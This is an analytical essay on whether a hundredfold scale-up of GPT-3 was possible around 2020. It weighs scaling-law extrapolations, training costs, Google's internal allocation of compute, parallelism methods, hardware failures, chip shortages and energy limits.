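This version of the argument allows for a sudden jump partly because belief in scaling can change much faster than the supply of chips. Gwern quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the one secret of the atomic bomb worth keeping was that it could be built. GPT-3 might likewise reveal that scaling works, since other laboratories had the paper and no longer had to guess whether a model of that size would be worth training.

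### Extending the line

Gwern's forecast used the line fitted in the GPT-3 paper, loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048, which gives 1.73 nats at GPT-3's compute. At a thousand times more it gives

2.57 × 3,640,000^−0.048 ≈ 2.57 × 0.484 ≈ 1.24 nats.

Gwern then asked what this further drop of about 30% might bring, if GPT-3 had gained so much by halving GPT-2's loss. The supposed halving, which mixes bits with nats, goes back to a perplexity of about 10 that Gwern read off a graph by Radford (2019) for GPT-2. Perplexity is the number of equally likely choices that would leave a guesser just as uncertain, and its logarithm is the loss. A logarithm to base 2 gives the essay's 3.3, while the natural logarithm gives 2.3. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for a fully trained model of a given size agrees with the lower figure. For GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters it gives

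(8.8 × 10^13 ÷ 1.5 × 10^9)^0.076 ≈ 2.30 nats.

On identical text, loss fell from GPT-2 to GPT-3 by less than the quarter these figures imply. On the Penn Tree Bank, an older test set, perplexity fell from 35.8 to 20.5. That corresponds to a drop in loss from 3.58 to 3.02 nats, or 16%.

With the units corrected, a thousandfold scale-up looks more attractive than it did in the essay. It would lower the loss by 28%, a slightly larger proportional drop than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

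| | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss (nats per token) | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | tens | 2.30 | 10 |
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | 1.73 | 5.7 |
| 100 times GPT-3 | 364,000 | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 times GPT-3 | 3.64 million | 1.24 | 3.5 |
| Gwern's guess at a human | 8 billion | 0.86 | 2.4 |

This all assumes the trend line stays straight. A loss of 1.24 is far below the 1.7 nats at which Kaplan and colleagues suspected that models might have nothing more to learn from text.

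The last row comes from a footnote. Judging from a few benchmarks with patchy human scores, Gwern guessed that GPT-3 had about twice the error of a person predicting the same text. On the fitted line, halving GPT-3's loss takes 2.2 million times its compute, which would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020. If the compute used in the largest runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, someone would reach that level in 2027. The price would fall to $1 billion in 2038 if the cost of compute halved every 16 months. Gwern called the extrapolation irresponsible, and it is very sensitive to the guess about human loss. Because the exponent is so small, raising that guess by 10% cuts the required compute by a factor of seven.

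Still, on these figures, nobody in 2020 could afford a model that predicted text as well as a person. Gwern also suggested that a hundredfold scale-up might give human-like performance in many domains. Both claims can be right only if a model reaches that performance well before it predicts text as well as a person.

Gwern expected a slightly lower loss to bring new abilities because the easy gains come first. A model improves quickly by learning spelling and common words. Learning to match "she" to a woman's name lowers the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, though any reader would notice a wrong pronoun. Keeping track of whether someone in a story is still alive lowers it by far less. Near human level, small reductions should therefore require something more like understanding. This helps explain how GPT-3 could gain so much from a modest fall in loss. It also implies that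 the most valuable abilities might come last, when each further reduction takes the most compute.

*larger language models may disappoint you* accepts the scaling projections but does not accept that a feasible scale-up would therefore bring a meaningful gain in intelligence. The projections matter a great deal if the important abilities are one order of magnitude of compute away, but they are useless if those abilities are a hundred orders away. Enthusiasts expected the shorter distance mainly because scaling had already worked once, between GPT-2 and GPT-3. That was real evidence, but it was only one step, and the loss curve does not show how many similar steps remain.

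### Having the money and spending it

Jones claimed both that somebody could pay for a run a hundred times larger and that somebody soon would. The first claim could be true even if the second were false. It depends on the premise about cost and on developers being able to buy enough chips, not on whether GPT-3 was useful.

Whether companies would spend the money depends on whether the people in charge of budgets believe the premises about economic value and continued improvement. Executives might withhold the money because they doubted scaling, even if it would have worked, or they might wrongly believe in it and spend a billion dollars on a model not much better than GPT-3. But the fear that the larger model would be transformative is justified only if the premise about improvement is true.

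Gwern accepted that the money was available and expected some further scaling, but doubted that many organisations would change their research philosophies, much less start an arms race. Jones had predicted that GPT-3 would change their minds. Nine months later he still believed that AI projects could have vastly larger budgets, but said that convincing the people with the money was much harder than he had thought.

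## The view that small budgets reflected reasonable doubt

Nine months after Jones's prediction, no company had announced a training run anywhere near a hundred times the size of GPT-3's. Google's inaction was the hardest to explain, because its researchers had invented the Transformer and it designed its own AI chips, TPUs. An early commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang?* objected that Google and DeepMind "aren't stupid" and wondered whether they had already trained a larger model without announcing it. Gwern's answer was that they had the means but didn't believe in scaling. A company could also have understood the scaling curves in 2020 and still decided that the next run wasn't worth the money.

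### What a larger run would have bought

On the line that Brown and colleagues fitted, loss falls as compute to the power 0.048. To halve the loss, a developer has to multiply the compute by

2^(1/0.048) ≈ 2^20.8 ≈ 1.9 million.

With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, and an exponent of 0.048 nearly doubles that. Small improvements look affordable only at first. At 0.048, cutting the loss by 10% takes about nine times the compute. If GPT-3's computing cost $5 million, a model with 10% less loss would cost about $45 million. Another 10% cut would bring the cost to about $400 million, and a third to about $3.6 billion.

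*The Scaling Paradox*, which Toby Ord wrote for Forethought, inverts the relation between compute and loss. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the Kaplan figures imply that the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable when the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of its size, but the powers they meet in practice are rarely above three. Ord also thought that better algorithms had not changed this basic pattern. They reduce the compute needed for any given level of accuracy by some factor, but reaching the next level still takes as many times more compute as before.

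He did not conclude that scaling was a bad investment. Financial returns might depend on accuracy quite differently from how accuracy depends on compute, and a system able to do half of all human work would justify enormous spending. If returns rose more than proportionally with spending, one would expect a few companies to each invest as much as they could.

Revenue would have to rise very steeply with accuracy to keep pace with compute. On the GPT-3 line, accuracy grows as C^0.048, where C is compute. If revenue grows as the m-th power of accuracy, it grows as C^(0.048m), and it keeps pace with compute only if m is at least about 21. A run with a hundred times GPT-3's compute raises accuracy by 25%, and that increase would have to multiply revenue by a hundred.

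A company can still profit when revenue lags behind compute, so long as the extra revenue exceeds the extra cost, here about $495 million. Whether it does depends on how much existing business the model affects. OpenAI was only starting to sell access to GPT-3 and would have had to multiply its sales many times over. Google took in more than $100 billion a year from advertising, so an increase of half a per cent would have covered the cost. This makes the search-and-advertising argument from the comments on Jones's post stronger than it first looks. But nobody knew whether a model with 25% better accuracy would sell half a per cent more advertising, or any more at all. Researchers could use the scaling laws to estimate very precisely what a lower loss would cost, but they had no formula for how much it would be worth.

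Other readers of Jones's post raised the same doubt in more concrete terms. One asked what would have happened if somebody had applied massive computing power to the AI algorithms of 1997. The results would have improved but might still have been useless. The reader who could not see what Google would do with GPT-3 also wondered how many people there could approve spending $15 million, since at least one of them would have to believe in a large market. A run a hundred times larger would have needed approval from someone much more senior.

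### Reasons to let someone else go first

Even a company that expected a larger model to be valuable had reasons not to build it first. The reader who brought up 1997 also raised the case of self-driving cars, which would clearly be worth a great deal. If training the system took $20 billion of computing and competitors eventually caught up, would the first company recover its money before then? Jones had played this risk down because he expected plenty of demand, but if five companies can offer the same model, competition may lower the price and give customers most of the benefit.

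Waiting also made the run cheaper. *The Scaling Hypothesis* uses an estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance halves every 16 months, counting both cheaper hardware and better methods. On that estimate, a run that cost $500 million in 2020 would cost $250 million 16 months later and about $50 million after four and a half years. A company should have waited those 16 months unless it expected to earn more than $250 million from having the model sooner. Two years after GPT-3, Meta trained a deliberate copy of it and probably paid about a seventh of what OpenAI had paid for the final run, mostly because newer Nvidia chips did far more work for a similar rental price.

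This argument is limited because costs fall partly as people learn to train large models, and that learning slows if every company waits for the others.

Gwern's remark that GPT-3 was an obsolete design suggests that a better design would do even more, but also that 2020 was a bad time to spend half a billion dollars on the old one. A commenter guessed that Google was looking for better architectures and thought it a little early to scale up existing ones. The reply was that if current models could reach something close to AGI with 10,000 times more compute, looking for better ones made no sense. That conclusion follows only for someone who already accepts the premise. The scaling advice of the time also turned out to be poor, and a company that followed it in 2020 would have trained its model on far too little text.

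### The case that conviction was missing

Gwern knew most of these objections and thought they missed what was happening inside the laboratories. According to Gwern, Google Brain, Google's main AI research group at the time, was too practical and focused on the short term to fund expensive, speculative projects. It did build some very large models, but mainly when it expected to use them in a product such as Google Translate.

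DeepMind held what Gwern called the "weak scaling hypothesis". Its leaders expected to reach AGI by working out the algorithms of the mammalian brain one module at a time. Each module might need a lot of compute, and DeepMind was willing to pay for that once it had a working design, as with AlphaZero and the StarCraft program AlphaStar. But people had to invent the modules first, which Gwern guessed would take another decade or two. To anyone who held this view, building a much larger text predictor meant scaling up only one part, and perhaps not the most interesting one.

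Both sides say that Google and DeepMind doubted that scaling GPT-3 up a hundredfold would be worth the cost, but they disagree about whether the doubt was justified. Gwern attributed the doubt to people too invested in their own methods to admit that a simpler one had won. Some of the evidence for this was researchers' scorn on Twitter, which is weak evidence of what a company's budget committee thinks. Better evidence was that by late October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, nobody else had published a comparable model larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters and predated GPT-3.

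Intelligent people who followed the field closely had doubts in 2020, including Gwern, who had never been convinced that a good enough text predictor must understand the world. The idea felt to Gwern like a magic trick. Sentences that require logic might be too rare to learn from, the models might have to be impossibly large, or they might go on memorising facts forever. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind, but none of those worries had been foolish. In *The Infinity Machine*, a 2026 book about DeepMind, Mallaby quotes a speaker who admitted, looking back, to having expected a "pathetic" result from models trained on trillions of words.

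Jones had assumed that his "massive update" on seeing GPT-3 was roughly typical, but later decided that it was a substantial outlier. He knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of GPT-3, even among people he would have expected to do so.

People can also believe something and not act on it. A commenter pointed out that anyone in the previous fifteen years could have thought that electric cars were the future, yet established carmakers were very slow to switch. Gwern agreed that nobody had seriously doubted it, but that the future was always far enough away for a small research programme to seem sufficient.

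OpenAI had less money and fewer staff than DeepMind, and Gwern thought it could never have won by DeepMind's methods. If it bet on scaling and lost, it would trail DeepMind, as it would have anyway. DeepMind had Google's cash flow behind it and didn't need to bet the company on anything. Gwern meant this as a criticism of DeepMind, but it also explains why the same bet can be sensible for a challenger and unattractive to an incumbent, even if they agree about the odds.

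### A bet with a cheaper bet in front of it

A company could have tried something between spending a billion dollars and spending nothing. The comment that called it "pants-on-head loony" not to spend a billion dollars for a 70% chance at a trillion leaves out that option. The following invented numbers illustrate its effect.

Suppose a run a hundred times larger than GPT-3 costs $1 billion. If scaling works, the company earns $10 billion from the model before rivals catch up, and if it doesn't, the company earns nothing. Suppose also that a tenfold run costs $100 million and shows reliably whether the larger one would work. A company that puts the chance of success at p can expect, in billions of dollars,

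10p − 1 from going straight to the large run, and

9p − 0.1 from testing first,

because in the second case it always pays for the test but pays for the large run only when the test succeeds.

| Chance that scaling works | Straight to the large run | Tenfold test first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$0.5 billion | +$0.35 billion |
| 30% | +$2.0 billion | +$2.6 billion |
| 70% | +$6.0 billion | +$6.2 billion |

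Testing first is better for anyone less than 90% sure, whether they are sceptical, undecided or fairly confident. An outsider who sees only a tenfold run can't tell which of these views the company held, so gradual growth in model size is poor evidence that companies lacked conviction.

The example leaves out the cost of delay. If the test takes a year, a rival may get to the market first. For the 70% believer, testing is worth only $200 million more than going straight ahead, so a delay that takes about $290 million off the prize cancels that advantage. That loss is about 3% of a $10 billion prize but only 0.03% of a trillion-dollar one. So anyone who accepted the commenter's figures and thought a competitor was close behind should have skipped the test. The 5% sceptic would still want to test first even if the delay cost more than half of the $10 billion. A sudden hundredfold jump would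 have been good evidence of strong belief, but its absence shows at most that no company believed all three of these things: that scaling would probably work, that the prize was huge, and that somebody else was about to take it. Gwern, who thought nobody else was even trying, had less reason than most to demand a rush.

Real tests are also less reliable than this one. OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 amounts to a test at just under a tenth of the full model's compute. Its loss was right on the trend, which would have encouraged a company to continue, but it was poor at arithmetic, and a manager who judged the model by its abilities might well have stopped there.

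### How the rivals behaved

In December 2020, about seven months after the GPT-3 paper, DeepMind finished training Gopher, a language model that outperformed GPT-3 on most tests where the two could be compared. The South Korean internet company Naver announced a Korean model with 204 billion parameters in May 2021, and the Israeli startup AI21 Labs followed in August with one of 178 billion. Google probably had PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, about 18 months after the GPT-3 paper, and Meta released OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, after about 23 months. By September 2022, at least 13 models of this class existed, including GPT-3.

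The intervals are not quite comparable, because those for Gopher and PaLM end when the model existed, while the one for OPT-175B ends when Meta published it. Google announced PaLM in April 2022, a month before Meta's release, but DeepMind kept Gopher private until December 2021. That delay affects Gwern's evidence. In October 2020, when there seemed to be no sign of a rival to GPT-3, DeepMind was about two months from finishing one, so the commenter who suspected a secret model was nearly right.

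None of these models was anything like a hundred times larger than GPT-3 in compute. Inspur, a Chinese technology company, used 4,095 petaflop/s-days for its Yuan 1.0, against GPT-3's 3,640. PaLM was much the biggest. Google trained it on 780 billion tokens, so by the 6ND rule it took

6 × (540 × 10^9) × (780 × 10^9) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP,

or eight times GPT-3's total. In his nine-month review, Jones had given up on a hundredfold run in the near term but still saw a substantial chance of a tenfold one within 18 months. PaLM came close to that about a year later.

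Companies would probably not have built a dozen such models in little over two years if they hadn't believed in scaling. But at least one should have gone much further if they had believed in it as Jones did. Instead, they matched GPT-3 and then exceeded it by a small factor. Companies following the staged strategy would have done this, but so would companies that mainly wanted to keep up with a competitor, and an outside observer could not tell the two apart.

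The speed of the copying also supports the cautious side, because a company that had spent $500 million on a larger model in 2020 could have expected competitors to match it within perhaps one or two years. But AI21 Labs had raised only about $35 million when it announced its model, so the training run must have been a very large commitment, and evidently some people with little money thought there was a market.

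The most telling comparison is between DeepMind and Google's own researchers, who had the same parent company and access to the same kind of chips. Google's researchers were also closer to the products that a better language model might improve. If careful accounting had decided the matter, Google should have moved first, or at least at the same time, but it took about eleven months longer. Differences in engineering could explain some of the delay, but people who were there mostly pointed to priorities. Geoffrey Irving, the last author on the Gopher paper, said DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019. He and his colleagues wanted them for alignment research, and GPT-3 then "did add an organizational push". Iulia Turc, a former Google Research engineer who worked on language models, said laboratories like Google's clearly had the resources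 for a GPT-3 even before OpenAI, but she was not sure it would have been a priority.

Irving's account fits poorly with Gwern's theory, since it means DeepMind had started the work before GPT-3 and for reasons unrelated to a race. But one of the people doing the work had just come from OpenAI, and may have brought some of the conviction that Gwern thought DeepMind lacked.

By 2022 Gwern's judgement of the laboratories had changed. In a reply under Jones's post two years after it appeared, Gwern wrote that DeepMind and Google Brain had both "moved enormously towards scaling", DeepMind fairly quickly and Google Brain perhaps somewhat more slowly. Their main problem now seemed to be organisational, as they could not release products and kept losing researchers to startups that could. Facebook's laboratory still puzzled Gwern. It was buying a lot of hardware and its best work depended on scale,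 yet its chief scientist, Yann LeCun, still scoffed at the idea. Gwern thought the laboratory was turning to scaling by default, because nothing else gave results worth publishing. Gwern's view of scaling itself had not changed, and *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written that May, maintained that the curves had still not bent.

### What people at Google said later

Internal records could settle much of this. If somebody at Google proposed a training run a hundred times larger in 2020 and managers turned it down after estimating what it would earn, then the small budgets reflected reasonable doubt, whether or not the estimate was right. If managers turned it down because they did not expect a larger model to be much better, Gwern was right about the lack of conviction, though the doubt might still have been reasonable. A third possibility is that people wanted such a run but no one had the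 authority to approve it. No such records are public, but several people involved have since talked about the period, and their accounts are closest to the third possibility.

David Luan gives the most detailed account. He ran engineering at OpenAI, then led Google's work on large language models for about a year and co-led Google Brain. In the Latent Space podcast interview *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he said that while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, he woke up every day worried that Google would get there first. Google had the chips and the inventors of the transformer, including Noam Shazeer, who had already given a talk about wanting a trillion-parameter model. Luan thought that if Google had given Shazeer half of its TPUs, it would have "destroyed" OpenAI.

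When Luan moved to Google, he learned why this had not happened. Google Brain allocated computing through an internal market, where researchers received credits to buy time on chips at prices set by supply and demand. Anyone who wanted a very large run had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. This system suited a laboratory where small groups of friends wrote papers together, which Luan said was how most AI research had worked until about 2017. But the system made a single huge project almost impossible, even if many people believed in it.

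Luan's account has its biases. He had worked for the winning side, and by the interview he was running Adept, a startup that sold AI agents to businesses, and expected newer companies to outdo the established ones in the same way. He also saw Google's system from the inside only after GPT-3 was finished. But Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, largely accepted the point when Latent Space put it to him in February 2026. He said he "would somewhat agree", and that he had once written a one-page memo telling colleagues they were being stupid to fragment their resources. At the time, Google Brain, other parts of Google Research and DeepMind were each building their own large models, dividing both the chips and the best people among them. The memo led to Gemini, the joint project that replaced these efforts.

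Dean was describing a somewhat later period than Luan. The DeepMind models he mentioned date from 2022, and work on Gemini began in early 2023. His evidence therefore shows that Google's efforts were still fragmented years after GPT-3, when the company had far less reason to doubt that scale mattered. Reasonable doubt about the value of a larger model also cannot explain why a company would pay for several competing ones.

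Google had not always used credits to allocate chips. In *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a 2026 conversation published by The Transcript Desk, Oriol Vinyals recalled a project with Dean in Google Brain's early years. When the team ran out of processors, somebody told Dean, who doubled their capacity by changing a number on an internal website. Dean said that exponential growth had eventually ended this. Once demand for chips exceeded supply, a senior researcher could no longer quietly back a favourite project, and credits were a fair way to divide the chips.

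Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, was more critical of the company. At Stanford in December 2025, he said that Google "for sure messed up" by underinvesting after the Transformer paper and not taking the opportunity seriously enough, as Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* reports. This comes close to conceding Gwern's case, although a founder speaking after a competitor's success is likely to think the right choice was obvious. Brin also said Google had been too scared to bring chatbots to the public because they "say dumb things", a reason that has little to do with scaling.

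That fear made a larger model worth less to Google. Shazeer helped build LaMDA, Google's first chatbot based on a large language model, in 2021. He then left, according to Fortune (2026), in frustration at how slowly the company was turning it into a product. If Google was not going to release a chatbot, it was right to expect little revenue from a better one. In that case, its doubts about the return on a larger model came partly from its own decision, and OpenAI, which had no search engine to protect, did not have to share them.

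Brin and Luan both say Google held back. Brin blames a failure to take the technology seriously, while Luan says some people there took it very seriously. They could both be right if those people were researchers and the people who controlled the budget had doubts. But Luan doesn't describe anyone at Google considering a training run a hundred times larger and rejecting it. In his account, Shazeer wanted a run like that and had to ask his colleagues for their credits to get it.

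## The view that engineering and chip supply, not money, set the pace

If Google had given Shazeer half its chips in 2020, he and his colleagues would still have had to make thousands of them work on a single model at once. An early commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang?* wondered whether anyone could do that yet. Perhaps developers had to train a model with 100 billion parameters before they could learn to train one with a trillion. Jones himself was unsure about networking, and he expected chips to run short if several companies scaled up together. If these doubts were right, a company with the money and conviction for a hundredfold run could still have needed years to carry it out.

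### Why a hundred small runs will not do

OpenAI had already trained GPT-3, so a company with a hundred times the money might have rented a hundred clusters like the one OpenAI used and trained a hundred models. Another of Jones's readers proposed a similar approach for anyone who couldn't connect enough chips to train a larger network, which was to train a smaller one many times and combine the answers. That takes no new engineering, but the reader conceded that the result might not match one larger network. Models trained in the same way on similar text tend to make the same mistakes, and combining their answers removes only the mistakes they don't share. The drop in loss that Kaplan and colleagues measured came from making a single model larger and training it on more text.

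A model as large as GPT-3 does not fit on one chip. The larger version of Nvidia's A100, which succeeded the V100 in 2020, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes nine of them to hold the 700 gigabytes of parameters that Li calculated for GPT-3. Training needs several times more memory, because the chips also have to store pending adjustments to the parameters and intermediate results. The 5 trillion parameters of a hundredfold run would alone fill 250 of these chips.

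A further obstacle is that training steps must run in order, because each step starts from the parameters the previous one produced. GPT-3's batches held 3.2 million tokens, so its training took about 94,000 steps. A hundred clusters would have to share the work within each step, since they could not run different steps at the same time.

The Kaplan scaling laws indicate how that work would grow. For a hundredfold increase in compute, the best division is roughly

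100 ≈ 29 (larger model) × 3 (larger batches) × 1.15 (more steps).

Larger batches are easy to spread across chips, because different chips can process different passages, but they help only up to a point. The algorithm uses each batch to estimate which adjustment would reduce the error on text in general, and once that estimate is accurate, more text hardly improves it. So a developer who wanted the hundredfold run to last about as long as GPT-3's could spread three times as much text over additional copies of the model. The remaining factor of 29 comes from the model itself, which the developer would have to split into many more pieces, on chips that constantly exchange intermediate results.

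### Three ways to divide a model

*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) explained how to combine the three main methods of dividing training across GPUs. Most of the researchers worked at Nvidia, and they published their software with the paper.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The groups communicate only once per step, when they average their adjustments at the end. But there can't be more copies than passages in the batch, about 1,560 for GPT-3, and well before that limit each chip has too little text to work efficiently.

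Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside each layer across several chips, which then have to combine their partial results four times per layer. For the 96 layers of GPT-3, that is 384 times for each piece of the batch. This is practical among the eight chips of one server, which have very fast links to each other. Links between servers are slower, and Narayanan and colleagues found that the method on its own stopped working well for models above about 20 billion parameters.

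Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, like stations on an assembly line. The last stations have nothing to do until the first piece of the batch reaches them, and the first stations run out of work before the last ones finish. With p stations and m pieces, the idle time as a share of the useful time is

(p − 1) ÷ m.

For a trillion-parameter model, Narayanan and colleagues used 64 stations. Each copy received 512 passages per step, so if the passages went through one at a time, the idle time would be 63 ÷ 512, or about 12%. Doubling the number of copies to use more chips, while keeping the same batch, would leave each copy only 256 passages and raise the idle time to about 25%. Narayanan and colleagues reduced the waiting by giving each chip several separate groups of layers, but this increased communication by the same factor.

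A poor combination of these methods could halve training speed, and sometimes adding chips did not increase it. The comparison below is for a model of GPT-3's size, trained on 300 billion tokens with the same batch size throughout. With ZeRO-3, a rival method, each chip stores a slice of the model and fetches the other slices as needed.

| A100 chips | ZeRO-3 alone | Three methods combined |
|---|---|---|
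| 384 | 90 days | 84 days |
| 768 | 74 days | 43 days |
| 1,536 | 74 days | 23 days |

A company that relied on ZeRO-3 alone and doubled its chips from 768 to 1,536 would have paid twice as much without finishing any sooner. The test slightly understates what ZeRO-3 can do, because developers can combine it with tensor parallelism, as Meta later did with a closely related method. But someone had to work that out, and in 2020 few people knew it.

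### How far the methods reached

Shortly before GPT-3, the state of the art in published work was *Megatron-LM* (2019), an Nvidia project that trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 chips. The cluster ran at 76% of the speed the chips would have reached if communication hadn't slowed them down. By April 2021, Narayanan and colleagues were running a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s at 52% of the chips' theoretical maximum speed, a share known as utilisation. Utilisation was nearer 39% without counting calculations that the chips repeated to save memory. They estimated from the measured speed that training on 450 billion tokens would take 84 days.

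By the 6ND rule, that run would have used almost nine times GPT-3's compute. So within a year of GPT-3, Nvidia had published a practical way to do a ninefold run in about three months. A hundredfold run on the same machine, at the useful speed of about 122 trillion operations a second per chip, would have taken

3.14 × 10^25 ÷ (3,072 × 1.22 × 10^14) ≈ 8.4 × 10^7 seconds,

or two years and eight months. To finish it in 90 days, a developer would have needed about 33,000 A100s, nearly eleven times as many as Narayanan and colleagues used.

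Training remained fairly efficient as clusters grew. Google trained PaLM on 6,144 of its TPU v4 chips and reached 46% utilisation, not counting repeated calculations. The fast network within each half of the system let Google avoid pipeline parallelism. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reached 55% on 12,288 chips with a model of GPT-3's size. Its paper *MegaScale* (2024) describes communication as the major bottleneck in such runs. ByteDance's engineers gained 6.2 percentage points of utilisation by having the chips calculate while data was in transit.

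Meta's Llama 3 is the most useful case because its largest version took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 121 times GPT-3's compute. It is a well-documented example of the kind of run Jones had in mind, though it came four years later. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips at a utilisation of 38% to 43%. The limit on batch size had only a small effect at this scale. When Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384 but kept the batch at 16 million tokens, each copy of the model had half as many passages to process, and utilisation fell from 43% to 41%.

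Engineers without this experience still struggle. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on 60 machines with Nvidia's newer B200 chips. When the team went from 16 machines to 60, the speed (presumably per chip) fell from 5,500 tokens a second to 4,267, and they had to change how they divided the model to regain the lost speed.

### Breakdowns

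Large clusters also break down more often, because the chips work in lockstep and one failure can stop all of them. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) illustrates the risk by equating one day on 4,096 chips with more than 11 years of use for a single chip. After a failure, the developer has to return to the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since.

Meta's first attempt at this scale went badly. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes training a copy of GPT-3 on 992 A100s, and Meta also published the team's logbook. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. For each manual restart, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed any that seemed faulty and resumed from a saved copy of the model. They replaced over 100 machines in a cluster that, with the usual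 eight chips per machine, had only 124. At the best speed reported, the training should have taken four or five weeks instead of two months.

Training was also unstable. At several points the loss shot up instead of continuing to fall. Zhang and colleagues found that they could usually recover by returning to an earlier copy of the model and lowering the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is. They also tried a simpler training algorithm, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Google's researchers saw about twenty such spikes while training PaLM. They went back about 100 steps and skipped a few hundred batches of text. To test whether the skipped text was at fault, they gave it to the model from a different starting point, and no spike appeared. So the cause was a combination of particular text and a particular state of the model, which nobody could have found by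 inspecting the text beforehand.

Not every training run of this size had as many problems as Meta's. An international collaboration trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on fewer than half as many chips. *BLOOM* (2022) reports one or two chip failures a week and a single loss spike, from which the model recovered quickly.

Two years after OPT, Meta did far better with Llama 3. Training was interrupted 466 times in a 54-day period, and 419 of the interruptions were unexpected, about one every three hours. Only three interruptions required significant manual work, and software handled the rest. Meta still spent over 90% of the time on useful training, so each interruption must have taken up less than 17 minutes on average. The training loss had few spikes, and none required engineers to intervene.

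*Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports over 40 interruptions in two weeks for OPT, which comes to about one per 8,300 hours of chip time. A figure from Meta in *TrainMover* (2024), 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 chips, gives nearly the same rate. Llama 3 had one unexpected interruption per 51,000 hours of chip time. At OPT's rate, a cluster of 16,384 chips would have stopped every half hour, and even if Meta had lost only 17 minutes per stop, that would have been more than half its time.

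This is decent evidence for the commenter's view that developers might have to learn at one size before attempting the next. A company that tried a hundredfold run with OPT's methods and machines would probably have wasted much of its money. Some of the improvement came from better hardware and published tools, so Meta did not necessarily learn everything from its own failures. But other people had to train large models to develop those tools. A training run of this size takes months, and a company cannot learn from it much faster by paying more.

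### Chips in 2020 and 2021

GPT-3's chips made up about 1% of Nvidia's sales in a quarter. How much training Nvidia's sales could have supported depends heavily on the chip. The table uses the speeds that developers actually reached in *Megatron-LM*, the trillion-parameter test and the Llama 3 run.

| Nvidia chip | Useful speed (trillion operations a second) | Chips for a hundredfold run in 90 days |
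|---|---|---|
| V100 | 29.5 | 137,000 |
| A100 | 122 | 33,000 |
| H100 | 400 | 10,000 |

In July 2020 Jones was thinking of V100s, and nobody had connected anything close to 137,000 of them to train one model. A developer who waited for the H100 could do the same run with a fourteenth as many chips, and so with far fewer connections and breakdowns. The better chips, which no company could have bought at any price in 2020, therefore spared network engineers much of the work they would otherwise have had to do.

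EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out in July 2020 to build a free copy of GPT-3, was short of chips. The group started with chips that Google lent to researchers, but concluded that training a model of that size on them would take more than two years. Then CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner turned cloud provider, offered it Nvidia chips for free. In early 2021 VentureBeat reported that the group hoped to finish as soon as August. Connor Leahy, one of the founders, told the outlet that the task was "very, very hard, but not impossible" for a group of smart people with an unreasonable amount of hardware.

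By July 2021, EleutherAI's volunteers had software they believed could handle models of 175 billion parameters or more, but a global chip shortage had delayed the hardware (EleutherAI, 2021). When CoreWeave's cluster was ready, they needed two weeks to get its network running properly. According to EleutherAI's account of its second year, the training run then crashed more than once because they forgot to clear space for saved copies of the model. In February 2022 they released a model with 20 billion parameters, which by the 6ND rule had taken about 15% of GPT-3's compute. Several leading members soon left for paid jobs elsewhere, and the group never trained a model of GPT-3's size.

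EleutherAI's experience supports the claim about chips better than the claim about engineering. A few volunteers, most of whom had other jobs, wrote plausible software in about a year, but CoreWeave, a commercial buyer, had to wait months for its chip order. The shortage did not affect everyone equally, since a technology giant would presumably have come earlier in Nvidia's queue, and Google could have used its own TPUs. But Google still had to have its chips manufactured, and as Luan described, its researchers were already competing for the ones it had.

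### Electricity

In November 2020 hippke, who had run the chess experiment, predicted that energy would become the constraint. *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* starts from the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows a conventional computer to use to erase one bit of information. Computers had become fifteen orders of magnitude more energy-efficient in eighty years, and hippke calculated that the newest chips used only about 1,175 times the minimum. At the current pace they would reach the limit in about 20 years, or in 10 allowing for losses in wiring and elsewhere. After that, developers could no longer count on cheaper computing, and progress would stall unless they found better algorithms quickly enough.

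The argument concerns the 2030s and later, and hippke's figures suggest that energy would not have limited a run with a hundred times GPT-3's computing in 2020. Hippke put GPT-3's electricity at $350,000, about 7% of the $5 million market price of its computing. At the same rate, the larger run would have used $35 million of electricity, a small part of its cost. Even this was probably too high, because hippke assumed that a V100 did only 7 trillion operations a second, a quarter of the figure Li used. Llama 3's chips drew at most 700 watts each. Running all of them for 70 days at hippke's price of ten cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $2 million, not counting power for cooling and other equipment.

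Several readers also disputed the longer forecast. One pointed out that algorithms were already improving as compute grew. OpenAI had found that training an image classifier to a fixed standard took 44 times less compute than seven years earlier. Another reader expected developers to use more power, since the sunlight falling on the United States carries at least 10,000 times the power that the country's computers consumed.

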